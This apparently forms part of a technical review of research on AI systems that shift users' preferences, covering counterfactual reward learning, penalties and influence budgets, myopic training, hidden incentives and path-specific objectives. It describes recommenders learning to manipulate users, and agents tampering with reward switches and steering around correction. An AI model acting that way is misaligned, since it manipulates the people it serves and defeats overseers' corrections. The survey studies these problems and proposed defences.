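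Fixing the baseline at the day Bob first used the AI prevents this. But guesses about what he would have wanted without it then become more speculative every year. After a decade, the assistant would be serving the tastes of a hypothetical Bob who has had different conversations from the real one, and perhaps has a different job and friends.

Other AI systems also complicate the comparison. Suppose ten recommenders all push Bob towards conspiracy theories, and any nine of them would be enough to convert him. Removing one changes nothing, so by the formal definition none of them influences him, although he would never have become a conspiracy theorist without them. Comparing Bob with how he would be in a world without any AI would show their joint effect. But that world would also lack whatever AI his friends, employer and doctor use, and nobody knows what he would want in it.

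### Armstrong's envelope

Stuart Armstrong discussed counterfactual preferences in an undated post called *Optimisation in manipulating humans*. He expected an AI told to satisfy human preferences to change people if it could, and thought that defining those preferences counterfactually might prevent this. But he found it unclear how to define them that way, so he looked for a test for manipulation instead. He proposed that if the values people end up with depend sensitively on the AI's initial goals, the AI has probably manipulated them. But he saw that this test could miss an AI that turns people into yes-men who agree to anything it suggests, because it would have reason to do so under many different goals.

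The counterfactual idea returned in a more exact form when Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied AI agents that learn what to maximize while already acting on it. They compare three instructions about a reward function written on paper in an envelope:

- If the agent must maximize the reward written there an hour ago, it can't affect what it is supposed to want.
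- If it must maximize the reward that will be there in an hour, it can write its own.
- If it must maximize the reward that would have been there in an hour had nobody turned it on, writing its own is pointless again, because that reveals nothing about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

To turn the third instruction into a general method, the designers pick a default policy π and give the agent whatever reward function it would have learned by following π. If μ is the environment, h a complete history of actions and observations, and P(R | h) the probability that the agent's learning process settles on reward function R after that history, then

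P(R | μ) = Σₕ P(h | π, μ) · P(R | h).

The agent's real actions don't appear in this formula, so it can't steer the result.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the method in a small grid world, where an agent could ask its mother or father whether to become a banker or a doctor. A banker received a reward of 10 for reaching the money, a doctor received 1 for reaching the stethoscope, and the agent lost 0.1 with each move. In one version, both parents would have said "doctor". The ordinary agent learned never to ask. It stayed undecided between the two careers and took the money, for an expected reward of 4.9, although it scored −0.1 by the doctor's reward, which either parent would have chosen. The counterfactual agent used the answer its mother would have given, went straight to the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

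That answer was correct because the researchers had set the default policy to asking the mother. If the parents had disagreed, a default of asking the father would have made the other career correct. The method stops the agent from choosing its own reward function, but leaves that choice to whoever picks the default.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge two further drawbacks. A learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly open to manipulation, so designers who want to rule manipulation out have to settle a great deal in advance. They may also have to define words such as "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine. The first drawback is awkward for a personal assistant, because its users will want to correct it as they go along. The phrase "had nobody turned it on" also needs interpreting. Someone who pays for an assistant that never starts will probably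 get annoyed and buy another one, and the designers presumably did not mean the preferences that person would have then.

Nobody can observe the preferences people would have had without the AI, however precisely those preferences are defined. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes a simpler version of this problem, in which each person would have some preference between any two chatbot replies, but researchers see only the choices people make about the pairs they are shown. When preferences develop over months, researchers would need to know how those months would have gone without the AI. Farquhar and colleagues show that experiments can't in general identify the effects their method needs beyond a single time step, so developers would have to rely on a model of how people change.

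## Can preference shifts be estimated in advance and penalized?

A developer with a model of how people change could predict, before releasing a system, how each version of it would shift users' preferences. The developer could then reject versions that would shift them too far, or train a version not to do so. Carroll and colleagues developed such a method for recommender systems in 2022 and tested it on simulated users.

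The method starts from a platform's existing records of the feeds it showed people and the items they picked. These records don't include people's preferences, so the method has to infer them.

### From clicks to forecasts

The method describes each item by a list of numbers, x. For a film, these might measure how funny or violent it is. A person's preferences at step t are a list of the same length, uₜ. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives x · uₜ, which Carroll and colleagues call engagement and which represents how much the person gets out of the item.

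Working back from clicks to preferences requires an assumption about how people choose. The paper uses a standard one from economics:

P(the person picks x) ∝ (share of x in the feed) × exp(β x · uₜ).

The number β represents how consistently people pick what they like. At β = 0 they ignore their preferences, and at a high β they nearly always pick their favourite. Without an assumption about this consistency, the same clicks could come from people with very different preferences. Someone who picks comedies half the time might like comedies and dramas equally, or might love comedies and click carelessly.

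The method then has four stages:

1. **Learn how preferences move.** A neural network reads a person's past feeds and clicks and produces a guess about their next preferences. The choice formula turns that guess into a prediction of the next click, and training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the clicks people really made.
2. **Simulate the new recommender.** Starting from a real person's history, the new recommender chooses a feed, the network predicts a click, and the developer adds both to the history and repeats. Averaging many such runs gives a forecast.
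3. **Reconstruct the past.** Earlier recommenders have already influenced existing users. A second network therefore estimates their initial preferences from their later clicks, and a third simulates how they would have developed from there under a different recommender.
4. **Compare the forecast with "safe" shifts.** These are shifts that the developer trusts not to be much of a problem.

Carroll and colleagues use two safe reference points. One is the person's initial preferences, which they call a very crude choice. The other is how preferences would develop under a random feed, their disputable stand-in for having no recommender. They suggest that a developer who can't say which shifts are good can still stay close to a few that seem harmless. They don't claim that all other shifts are bad, and the approach sometimes penalizes a harmless recommender.

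### The distance and the penalty

Let xₜ be the item a person picks under the new recommender, uₜ their preferences at that point, and ũₜ the preferences they would have had under the safe reference. The distance between the two courses of development is

D = Σₜ E[ xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · ũₜ ].

If a feed turns someone into a fan of conspiracy videos and then shows them conspiracy videos, their new preferences rate those videos highly, their safe preferences rate them poorly, and D is large. Training maximizes engagement minus a penalty for each distance:

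Σₜ E[ xₜ · uₜ ] − ν₁ D(initial) − ν₂ D(baseline),

where ν₁ and ν₂ set the size of the penalties.

This objective is made of familiar parts. If C, I and N are the current-, initial- and baseline-preference scores, with the random feed as the baseline, then the engagement term is C, D(initial) is C − I and D(baseline) is C − N. The whole objective becomes

(1 − ν₁ − ν₂) C + ν₁ I + ν₂ N.

The penalized recommender maximizes a weighted mixture of three of the candidate scores. Carroll and colleagues gave them equal weight, which corresponds to penalties of one third each. If the penalties added up to more than 1, C would have a negative weight, and the recommender would be rewarded for showing people things they currently dislike.

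The algebra also shows that D is not a distance in the usual sense. It is negative whenever people's safe preferences rate the items more highly than their actual preferences do, and it can be zero for someone who has changed a great deal. For example, if a feed of recipes gradually ended a reader's interest in politics but didn't change their enjoyment of recipes, D would be zero.

Over ten steps, the equal-weight objective gives these results for Bob, with "do nothing" as the baseline:

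| Bob's start and the AI's plan | Current | Initial | Baseline | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, do nothing | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Natural, always influence | 800 | −1,000 | −1,000 | −1,200 |
| Influenced, do nothing | −10 | −1,000 | −10 | −1,020 |
| Influenced, always influence | 1,000 | 1,000 | −800 | 1,200 |

The penalty protects natural Bob only because influenced Bob doesn't score conspiracy content highly enough. If he scored it at +300 instead of +100, influencing him would have the higher sum from six steps on. And if Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the AI keeps him one even with the penalty, because the baseline score favours letting him recover but the other two scores outweigh it. Carroll and colleagues describe combining several scores as a hedge, but here it doesn't protect a Bob who has already been influenced.

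### The experiment

The researchers tested the method in a simulation because only there could they know users' true preferences and check the method's estimates against them. They represented preferences and items as points on a circle. A user's engagement with an item was 1 if the item coincided with the user's preferences, 0 if it was at right angles to them and −1 if it was opposite. Users started with preferences near 130 degrees.

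Users chose more predictably in two regions of the circle than elsewhere: around 80 degrees, where β peaked at 1, and around 270 degrees, where it peaked at 4. A user offered equal amounts of a perfect match and an item at right angles to it would pick the match 73% of the time at 80 degrees and 98% of the time at 270. A recommender could therefore earn the most from users at 270 degrees, which is 140 degrees from where they typically started.

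The rule for how users' preferences changed came from a 2021 economic theory by Bernheim and colleagues, in which people partly choose their own preferences. Users drifted towards preferences they expected to be easy to satisfy, and they expected future feeds to resemble whatever dominated the present one. A recommender could therefore shift their preferences by filling the feed with one kind of item.

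The data consisted of 10,000 histories of ten steps each, of which the networks trained on 7,500. The researchers then trained four recommenders. Two maximized engagement alone and two maximized the penalized objective, and in each pair one considered only the next step while the other planned ahead. In the first test, the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, and the researchers scored them using the users' true rules of change:

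| Training | Current | Initial | Baseline | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement only, next step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Engagement only, long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Penalized, next step | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Penalized, long horizon | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Long-horizon training without a penalty earned the most engagement by moving users far from their initial preferences and concentrating them in one region. With a random feed, they would mostly have drifted to the other region. Judging by their initial preferences, users would have been roughly indifferent to what they ended up picking (a score of −0.08), and judging by the preferences they would have developed with a random feed, they would have mildly disliked it (−1.09). Training only for the next step pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly.

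With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender kept preferences much closer to both reference points. The items scored higher under its users' initial preferences (6.21) than under their current ones (5.28), so the "distance" from initial preferences was −0.93.

### Training on the learned user model

A company can't safely let an untested recommender experiment on its users until it learns not to manipulate them. Carroll and colleagues therefore repeated the long-horizon training with the learned user model in place of the users. They then scored the resulting recommenders twice, once with the users' true rules of change and once with the model's own estimates, which are all that a real developer would have:

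| Trained on the learned model | Current | Initial | Baseline | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement only, true score | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 | 3.36 |
| Engagement only, estimated score | 6.49 | −0.80 | 1.48 | 7.17 |
| Penalized, true score | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 |
| Penalized, estimated score | 5.78 | 4.94 | 4.41 | 15.15 |

The penalty worked almost as well as before, with a true sum of 15.52 compared with 16.05. The penalized recommender also ranked far above the unpenalized one in the estimates. The researchers take this as initial evidence that developers could detect and penalize preference shifts without observing a preference.

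However, the estimates were least accurate for the recommender that scored worst by users' baseline preferences. This unpenalized recommender had a true score of −1.83 but an estimated score of +1.48. The unpenalized recommender trained directly on users had a true score of −1.09 and an estimated score of +2.05. A developer using the estimates to choose between a penalized and an unpenalized version would still have chosen correctly. But a developer who released any recommender with an estimated baseline score above zero would have released both of the recommenders that drove people away from their preferences.

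The baseline estimate is the hardest to make because it concerns a past that never happened. When tested separately, the network that simulates alternative pasts generally did somewhat worse than the others.

### How much does the experiment show?

The summed score rose from 6.33 to 16.05 partly because one recommender was trained to maximize that sum and the other to maximize only one part of it, so the comparison mostly confirms that the training worked. The engagement figures are more informative because they show how much engagement is lost when preference shifts are penalized. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but engagement fell 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which few companies would consider slight. The penalized recommender also got less engagement than the ordinary one that considers only the next step.

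Giving the three scores equal weight is a value judgment. The ranking of these two long-horizon recommenders doesn't depend on it much, since the unpenalized one ranks higher only if engagement counts more than 5.4 times as much as each of the other two scores. But someone who thinks only a person's current preferences matter would give the other two scores no weight and would regard the penalty as a pure loss.

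The simulation also suited the method. The researchers designed it so that a recommender would gain by shifting users' preferences, and they note that this may not be true in real settings. In half of the histories, users had seen the random feed 80% of the time, so the network had plenty of data close to the baseline it later had to predict. A company with records of only personalized feeds would have much less of this data.

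The network also received the correct choice formula. With a moderately wrong formula, it still inferred preferences nearly as well as an exact calculation that used the true rules of change, but larger errors in the formula made the results worse. Developers would notice some of these errors because a worse formula also predicted clicks less accurately, but they could miss others because different preferences can produce exactly the same pattern of clicks.

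It is also unclear whether long-horizon recommenders on real platforms benefit from changing people. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses a live video recommender trained by reinforcement learning, in which one modification raised watch time by 0.85%. According to the survey, the original study did not isolate whether the recommender's effect on users' later states contributed to its gains.

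### Penalizing harm instead of change

A developer could avoid choosing a safe baseline by penalizing a specific harm. But Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, prove that such a penalty can be useless if the recommender treats preferences as fixed. In their model, the recommender never shows harmful items, but a user who rejects its suggestions looks elsewhere and may find some. The recommender maximizes

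P(click) − λ P(harm), where P(harm) = (1 − P(click)) × h.

Here λ is the size of the penalty, and h is the chance that a user who looks elsewhere picks something harmful. If preferences are fixed, h is fixed too, and the recommender can reduce harm only by getting more clicks. So for any λ, the best policy is to show people whatever they like most, and the penalty has no effect on what the recommender does.

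When people's tastes shift towards what they choose, h depends on earlier recommendations. For instance, a run of violent but permitted films could make someone more likely to seek out worse ones elsewhere. Chee and colleagues tested recommenders that accounted for this, using real film ratings as a starting point and simulating how tastes changed. These recommenders did up to 77% better than the alternatives at combining clicks with low harm. A penalty on harm therefore still needs a model of how people change, even though it needs no baseline.

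### Predictions about real people

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested a penalty on preference shifts with real users. The closest study tested whether shifts in beliefs can be predicted. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people in the US and UK rated a statement, such as that overworking can improve life outcomes, from 0 to 100. They then discussed a related question with GPT-4o and rated the statement again. In some conversations, the chatbot had a hidden aim, such as making the person more dependent on it. Four language models then predicted each person's second rating from the first rating and the conversation.

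The predicted changes correlated with the real ones at between 0.38 and 0.46, but the models' errors were nearly as large as if they had always predicted no change. People's ratings moved by about 16 points on average, up or down, so predicting no change would have been wrong by about 16 points on average. The best model was wrong by 14.3 points and the worst by 16.6. Giving the models each person's demographics and personality scores did not reliably help. Automated tools for detecting manipulative language did worse, and nearly all of their scores had no significant relationship with how far people's ratings moved.

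This task was easier in one way than a developer's, because the models could read the conversation that caused the change, while a developer making a forecast before release has to predict the conversation too. But Shen and colleagues used general-purpose models without training them for the task, and much stronger models are now available. Their results are a baseline to improve on and don't show that prediction is impossible.

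Learning from real records also requires distinguishing tastes people already had from tastes they acquired through what they watched. If someone watches three thrillers in a row, the first may have made them like thrillers, or they may have liked thrillers all along. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), which uses evidence from Netflix, traces this problem to 1981 work by the economist James Heckman. It also stresses that estimates of what people like must account for what the service recommended to them.

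Even when a system hasn't influenced people's preferences, their clicks are an imperfect guide to what they say they want. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the interests that 698 news readers had listed in their profiles with the categories they clicked on. On average, only 23% of the categories on either list were on both. The category a reader clicked most was among their stated interests 77% of the time, so clicks did provide some information about those interests. But a forecast based on clicks would not match how many of these readers describe their own interests.

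A measured shift in preferences may reflect a user discovering what she already liked. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models a consumer who is unsure of her own tastes and learns them from what a provider offers her. She learns much more from varied offerings than from similar ones, which give her redundant experiences. For example, someone who is shown only Scandinavian crime dramas can't tell whether she likes crime dramas or Scandinavian shows. If a recommender showed her something new and revealed a taste she already had, her clicks would change, and a network whose only input is clicks could misclassify this as a change in her preferences.

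Language models could simulate users in such tests. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 simulated users received only action and horror films. They tended to rate those genres higher as they scrolled, especially after 20 pages, and generally rated very different genres lower. This matches a known effect of repeated exposure on people, but a language model may reproduce it because its training data describes how people behave. The paper calls for more validation.

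Real commercial data exists. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse* (2023) applied a measure of preference manipulation to Amazon book data, noting that most earlier studies had used MovieLens, a university film site with less commercial reason to manipulate users. *PersonaMem-v3* tracks people's interests through a million real engagement events, though it is meant to improve how AI systems personalize. Records like these could be used to train a forecasting model. But a fair test would also require predicting the effects of a new recommender, releasing it to some randomly chosen users, and checking the predictions against what happened to those users.

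### Keeping preferences where they started

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, made stability itself the goal. They also represent preferences and items as directions. If p is a person's preference and q the item they see, the preference moves to

p + η (p · q) q, rescaled to length 1,

where η is the strength of the effect. If the person likes the item, p · q is positive and the preference moves towards it. If they dislike it, the preference moves away.

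In this model, pleasing people is almost trivially easy. The recommender finds any item that a person likes slightly and shows it again and again until they love it. It needs to learn very little about them, because it changes them to suit the item. Dean and Morgenstern therefore replace enjoyment with a score that is highest when the person stays exactly as they were:

Σₜ pₜ · p₀.

Unlike the initial-preference score, this directly rewards preserving the original preferences, so it would count Derek's change of mind about poetry as a loss.

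Always showing the item closest to someone's preferences doesn't keep them stable. Unless the match is exact, repetition draws the person towards the item, and the loss grows in proportion to time. A random mix of items can work better, because their pulls can cancel out. Suppose someone's preference points to 0 degrees and the only items available are 30 degrees to either side. Showing just one of them eventually moves the person the full 30 degrees. If the recommender shows each item half the time, the long-run direction is the dominant eigenvector of the average of qqᵀ, which here is the matrix

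diag(cos² 30°, sin² 30°) = diag(0.75, 0.25).

The larger entry belongs to the original direction, so the person stays there. With items 60 degrees to either side, the entries swap places and the mix no longer keeps the person there. A small lean towards one item makes the person enjoy it more and the other less, so the lean keeps growing. The method therefore works only if the catalogue has suitable items on different sides of a person's tastes. The proof also assumes that each new item affects people less than the one before.

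The recommender also has to know the person's initial preferences. Dean and Morgenstern prove that it can in principle infer them from ratings of sufficiently varied items, but they leave a practical method for noisy ratings to future work.

A more basic problem is that the model assumes people's preferences change only when the recommender changes them, so people lose nothing if it keeps their preferences fixed. Real people's preferences also change for other reasons, as Dean and Morgenstern acknowledge in their list of open questions. A recommender rewarded for stability would then be rewarded for preventing those changes too, which would make lock-in its goal instead of a side effect.

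People can also limit shifts in their own preferences. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, model users who know that content affects them and respond by consuming less of it. They show mathematically that this can prevent or limit unwanted shifts while users still get some benefit from the platform. This approach requires no penalty and no cooperation from the company, but it works only if people notice the influence, which the participants in the Hong Kong study of moral persuasion apparently did not.

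### An influence budget

In 2026, Kanwal and Tran proposed an influence budget that limits preference change instead of forbidding it. The budget caps both the total distance from a baseline and the distance at any one step. The proposal also includes other constraints, such as one on whether people later endorse what happened. It has no experiment, but some of its consequences can be worked out by hand.

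The budget adds up the distance at every step, so a lasting change keeps using it. A tutor that got a student to love history in the first week of a 40-week course would use 40 times as much of the budget as one that did so in the last week, which penalizes the better tutor.

It also gives an AI that gains from changing people a reason to change them late. Suppose the distance between natural and influenced Bob is 1, measured after each step, and an AI scored by his current preferences has a budget of 3 for ten steps. Its best plan is to leave him alone for seven steps and influence him for the last three. This earns 70 − 100 + 200 = 170 points, compared with 100 for never influencing him. Bob ends up a conspiracy theorist even though the AI has stayed within its budget.

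Kanwal and Tran intend the per-step limit to prevent rapid change, but as written it limits how far people are from the baseline, not how fast they move. With a limit of 2, an AI could move someone to 2 units on one side of the baseline on Monday and 2 units on the other side on Tuesday, a jump of 4. To limit speed, the rule would have to compare how far the person moves during each step with how far they would have moved under the baseline.

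Any such rule needs a measure of distance between states of mind, and the choice of measure depends on how developers represent preferences. If they use a list of numbers, they can use the ordinary geometric distance, but then a one-unit change in someone's taste for jazz counts as much as a one-unit change in how much they care about their children, unless someone weights the two differently. If they represent preferences as probabilities of choosing each option, Kanwal and Tran suggest measures such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the Wasserstein distance. The Jensen–Shannon divergence doesn't account for how similar the options are, so switching entirely from jazz to blues counts the same as switching entirely from jazz to extremist speeches. The Wasserstein distance can count the second switch as larger, but only after someone has decided how far apart all the options are.

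Since nobody can observe preferences directly, Kanwal and Tran also suggest comparing what people would choose in a fixed test situation. This is probably the most practical option, because a company could give the same test to users of the AI and to a control group. But it would detect only the changes that affect people's choices in the test. Alice might order the same salad from the same menu as before, even though she no longer minds the idea of giving up her diet next week.

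## Can the AI be trained to have no incentive to change preferences?

Penalties and budgets need a measure of how far someone's preferences have moved. Other proposals try to avoid needing one. They leave the AI's score mostly unchanged, but train the AI so that it gains nothing by changing the person. If turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist can't raise the score, the AI has no reason to do it, and nobody has to decide how bad it would be.

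### Looking less far ahead

The simplest way to remove the gain is to stop the AI from planning for it. A *myopic* system considers only its next step. If it uses current preferences, it picks the action with the highest

E[ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

and ignores everything afterwards. Such a system always leaves natural Bob alone.

Researchers used to disagree about whether short horizons were safer. Some recommended them to protect against influence. Others gave examples of systems that influence people within a single step, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by showing that a shorter horizon has three separate effects.

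One effect of training an AI over fewer steps is that it can learn fewer kinds of influence. If changing someone's preferences takes N steps, a system trained over fewer than N steps can't complete the change during training and therefore can't learn to make it. The same limit stops it from learning to teach a difficult idea over many lessons.

A shorter horizon also reduces the incentive to influence people slowly. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the recommender that learned to polarize people gave up clicks early on to gain more later. A system that optimized only for the next click would not have accepted that loss. The long-horizon theorem describes the opposite extreme, where any fixed loss is worth accepting once the horizon is long enough.

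The third effect is harmful, because a system with a short horizon ignores the later harm from its influence. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a clickbait example. Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that a trusting reader scores clickbait at 12 and ordinary news at 10, but a single piece of clickbait leaves the reader permanently disillusioned, so that they score everything at 4 afterwards. A myopic system shows clickbait immediately, because 12 is more than 10. Over ten steps it earns 12 + 9 × 4 = 48, while showing only news would have earned 100. A system that looks two steps ahead starts with news, because news followed by clickbait earns 22, while clickbait followed by anything earns 16. If it makes a new two-step plan at every step, it keeps postponing the clickbait and never shows it.

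Here is what the AI does first in each case, if it adds up current-preference scores:

| Steps ahead | Natural Bob | The trusting reader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leave him alone | Clickbait |
| 2 | Leave him alone | News |
| 3 or more | Influence him | News |

A horizon of two steps protects both people only because of the particular numbers used. If natural Bob objected half as strongly and gave −50, influencing him would already earn 50 points over two steps, compared with 20 for leaving him alone. No horizon would then protect both him and the reader.

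The two cases differ in what happens to the score after the person changes. Disillusioned readers respond badly to the feed, so a system that looks far enough ahead learns to avoid disillusioning them. Influenced Bob responds well, so looking further ahead doesn't teach the system to avoid influencing him. A longer horizon therefore protects people from changes that leave them dissatisfied, but not from changes they come to like.

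Developers also have to decide how long a step is. A chatbot trained on ratings of single replies is myopic about the conversation, but it can still flatter the user within a single reply.

### Systems that look further ahead than intended

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) found that a system can act far-sightedly even when each part of it learns only from immediate rewards. The paper studies systems that improve their results by changing the people or data they will encounter next. For example, a news recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks can do better by learning its readers' tastes, but also by making those tastes more predictable or driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict.

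In their terms, an incentive is *present* if some behaviour would improve the system's performance, *revealed* if the training method would lead the system to learn that behaviour, and *hidden* if it would not. Making a recommender myopic only hides the incentive to change its users, so another change to the training could reveal it.

To test for this, Krueger and colleagues used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a system plays against its own previous move. Its rewards are:

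| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more reward now but lowers the reward at the next step by 1, so a system that optimizes only its immediate reward should defect every time. Cooperating represents giving up clicks today to make users easier to please tomorrow. A supposedly myopic system fails the test if it learns to cooperate.

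Ordinary learning methods with no second layer of training almost always passed the test. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a system, compares them at intervals and replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each copy still learned only from its immediate reward. But copies that happened to cooperate were in a better position at the next step, so they scored well and were more likely to be copied. With large populations, the systems often failed the test.

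A system can learn to cooperate without a second layer of training. In three of five runs, a version of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, cooperated 80–90% of the time even though it gave no weight to the future. A system that usually repeats its last action mostly gets two of the payoffs in the table, −0.5 for defecting after defecting and 0 for cooperating after cooperating. It rarely tries switching, so its estimates for the two actions can stay close together, and it goes on cooperating.

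The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, rotates the copies through parallel versions of the environment. If a copy gives up reward now, the next copy in that environment gets the benefit. This reduced cooperation to nearly normal levels, except in some small populations, where it still occurred up to 20% of the time.

Context swapping worked poorly in their simulated news service. Users there became more interested in whatever topic the recommender put at the top, and users who liked what they saw visited more often. With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner but also changed users' interests faster and further. A single type of user typically dominated the audience after a few hundred steps. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those trained this way caused more change than equally accurate ones trained without selection. Below 60% they caused less,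 so a system may need to be fairly accurate before it can exploit its users.

The simulation guarantees that recommendations change people, as Krueger and colleagues emphasize. It tests whether a different training method makes the change larger when the measure of success stays the same. The question matters outside simulations because companies also select among trained recommenders. A company might train several recommenders on the next click, then keep whichever retained the most users over three months. None of the recommenders plans three months ahead, but the company's choice favours the ones that act as if they did.

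### Cutting the path through the person

A more precise remedy would let the AI plan as far ahead as it likes but leave its influence on the person out of the plan. Farquhar and colleagues designed their training method, *path-specific objectives*, to do this. They start from a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what affects what. For an assistant, the diagram has two main chains:

- action → outside world → reward
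- action → person's state of mind → reward

Other arrows connect the chains over time. What happens in the world affects what people want later, which in turn affects what they do in the world.

An AI can have a reason to control something only if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to its reward. Farquhar and colleagues therefore cut every arrow that carries the action's effects into the person's state of mind, including the indirect ones that go through the world. They keep the arrow from state of mind to reward, so the person's preferences still matter. But the calculation uses the preferences the person would have had if the AI had taken some default action:

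score of action a = E[ Σₖ R_θ̄ₖ(sₖ, aₖ, sₖ₊₁) ],

where θ̄ₖ is the person's state of mind at step k under the default. The actions after a are the ones the AI currently expects to take. If it turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, his new enthusiasm would add nothing to this sum.

The designers can work out θ̄ by simulating a trusted default policy, assuming a simple rule for how people change on their own, or holding the person's present state of mind fixed. Simulation gives something close to the baseline-preference score. Holding the present state fixed gives something close to the initial-preference score, except that the starting point resets at each decision. The designers therefore still choose a time index when they pick a default.

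Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects the 10 points. An agent with a path-specific objective plans as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so pushing gains it nothing and it takes the long route.

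They then gave the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes pushed the person in by mistake. When that happened, it took the short route. The researchers consider this desirable in many cases, because the agent adapts to changes without deliberately causing them. But the agent has no more reason to prevent such accidents than to cause them.

They also tested path-specific objectives in Krueger's simulated news service, with 10 types of user, 10 types of article and a population of 20 recommenders. They treated users' interests as off limits but allowed the recommenders to earn loyalty through good service. At each selection round, they scored the recommenders as if users' interests had not changed, had developed under random recommendations, or had moved slightly towards each user's favourite topic.

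All three versions slowed the drift in users' interests, and the one based on random recommendations did marginally better than the others. The recommenders stayed about as accurate, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping reduced drift at first, but it eventually made the recommenders more accurate. Accurate recommenders show people the same topics repeatedly, so drift then increased.

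Path-specific objectives didn't stop users' preferences from drifting. Users still became more interested in whatever they saw, and even a recommender that chose at random changed their preferences somewhat.

### Changing someone on purpose and by accident

Farquhar and colleagues count influence as intentional if the AI both causes a change and has an incentive to cause it. In practice, the test is whether the AI would have chosen the same action if the action had left the person unchanged. The polarizing recommender would not have, because its early sacrifice was worthwhile only because it changed its users. With the path cut, it would have no reason to make that sacrifice.

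But suppose the article a reader would find most interesting today is also the one most likely to radicalize them. A recommender with the path cut still shows it, because it is interesting. The radicalization is a systematic side effect, since the same kind of reader will see the same kind of article every time. Farquhar and colleagues call such cases incentivized side effects and leave them to future work. Under Carroll and colleagues' broader definition, the recommender may still have an influence incentive, because every best policy could change the reader.

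Giving the AI an incentive to keep people's preferences as they are would risk locking in their current preferences. Krueger and colleagues point out that having no incentive to change preferences is different, and often better. An AI that is indifferent to whether someone's preferences change has no reason to stop them from hearing a good argument that might change them.

Whether indifference is safe depends on how easily people change when nobody is trying to change them. Farquhar and colleagues call something *stable* if actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to harm it. They compare it to a puzzle box that comes apart when pressed in the right places but survives fumbling, or even use as a mallet. If people are like this, removing the incentive removes most of the danger, because an AI with nothing to gain from changing people won't search for ways to do it. They suggest that political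 beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves while others pull them in several directions. They know of no way to prove that something is stable, though one example can show that it isn't.

Two of the 2026 trials give this assumption mixed support. Rahman and colleagues found a short-lived shift in values, which seems to fit the assumption. Shi and colleagues found that participants' preference for confiding in an AI grew over a month, which fits it less well.

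Neither trial can show whether the influence was intentional in Farquhar's sense. Nobody instructed ChatGPT to make people prefer confiding in an AI, but its training may have rewarded behaviour that has this effect. To find out, researchers would have to train the same model so that changing users' preferences could not increase its reward, then see whether it behaved differently. The effect on users could be the same whether or not it was intentional.

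### Feedback the AI can't profit from changing

We have assumed so far that the AI's designers know how people's reactions translate into reward. Usually the AI has to learn this from feedback while it is acting. It can then also raise its reward by influencing the feedback, which changes how it learns to calculate that reward.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study this question with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its user wants diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The mistake is corrected if the agent walks past the user. The grid also contains two switches that let the agent set its own reward for each kind of object to −1 or +1. An ordinary agent sets both to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds.

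One remedy is to have the agent judge every plan by its current reward function. It then gains nothing by flipping the switches, but it may still avoid correction, depending on what it expects its future self to do. If it foresees that a corrected version of itself would go after diamonds, it avoids the user to protect its current goal. If it plans as though it will always pursue its current goal, it has no reason to avoid the user or touch the switches. When a correction comes, it starts pursuing the new goal.

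This unaware agent is the 2021 design mentioned earlier as similar to the initial-preference score. It accepts correction easily but doesn't prepare for it. Everitt and colleagues point out that it may get into a position from which it can't achieve its next goal.

The proof also assumes that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. This is reasonable for a file on a computer but not for a person's preferences, because people act on them. That is why the robot in the cooking game kept the player away from onions. Even if the robot were unaware that its own goal might change, it could still have a reason to control what the player likes.

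Alternatively, the agent can treat the person's preferences as an unknown fact and their feedback as evidence about it. Under similar assumptions, the agent's only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. That is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues note that an agent might forcefully interrogate its user. The agent also needs a model of how feedback relates to what people want, which the designers have to supply because the agent never observes the true preferences and so can't learn the model from data. The usual model, in which people act more or less rationally to get what they want, doesn't describe feedback that the agent has corrupted.

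### The robot that cooks or washes

In *Reward function learning* (2018), Armstrong describes what an AI would need to learn someone's preferences without steering the result. His example is a household robot that has two pizzas to cook and one patch of mud to wash, but doesn't yet know whether its job is cooking or washing. If its job is cooking, it gets half a point for each pizza. If its job is washing, it gets half a point for the mud. It loses 0.05 points for every move.

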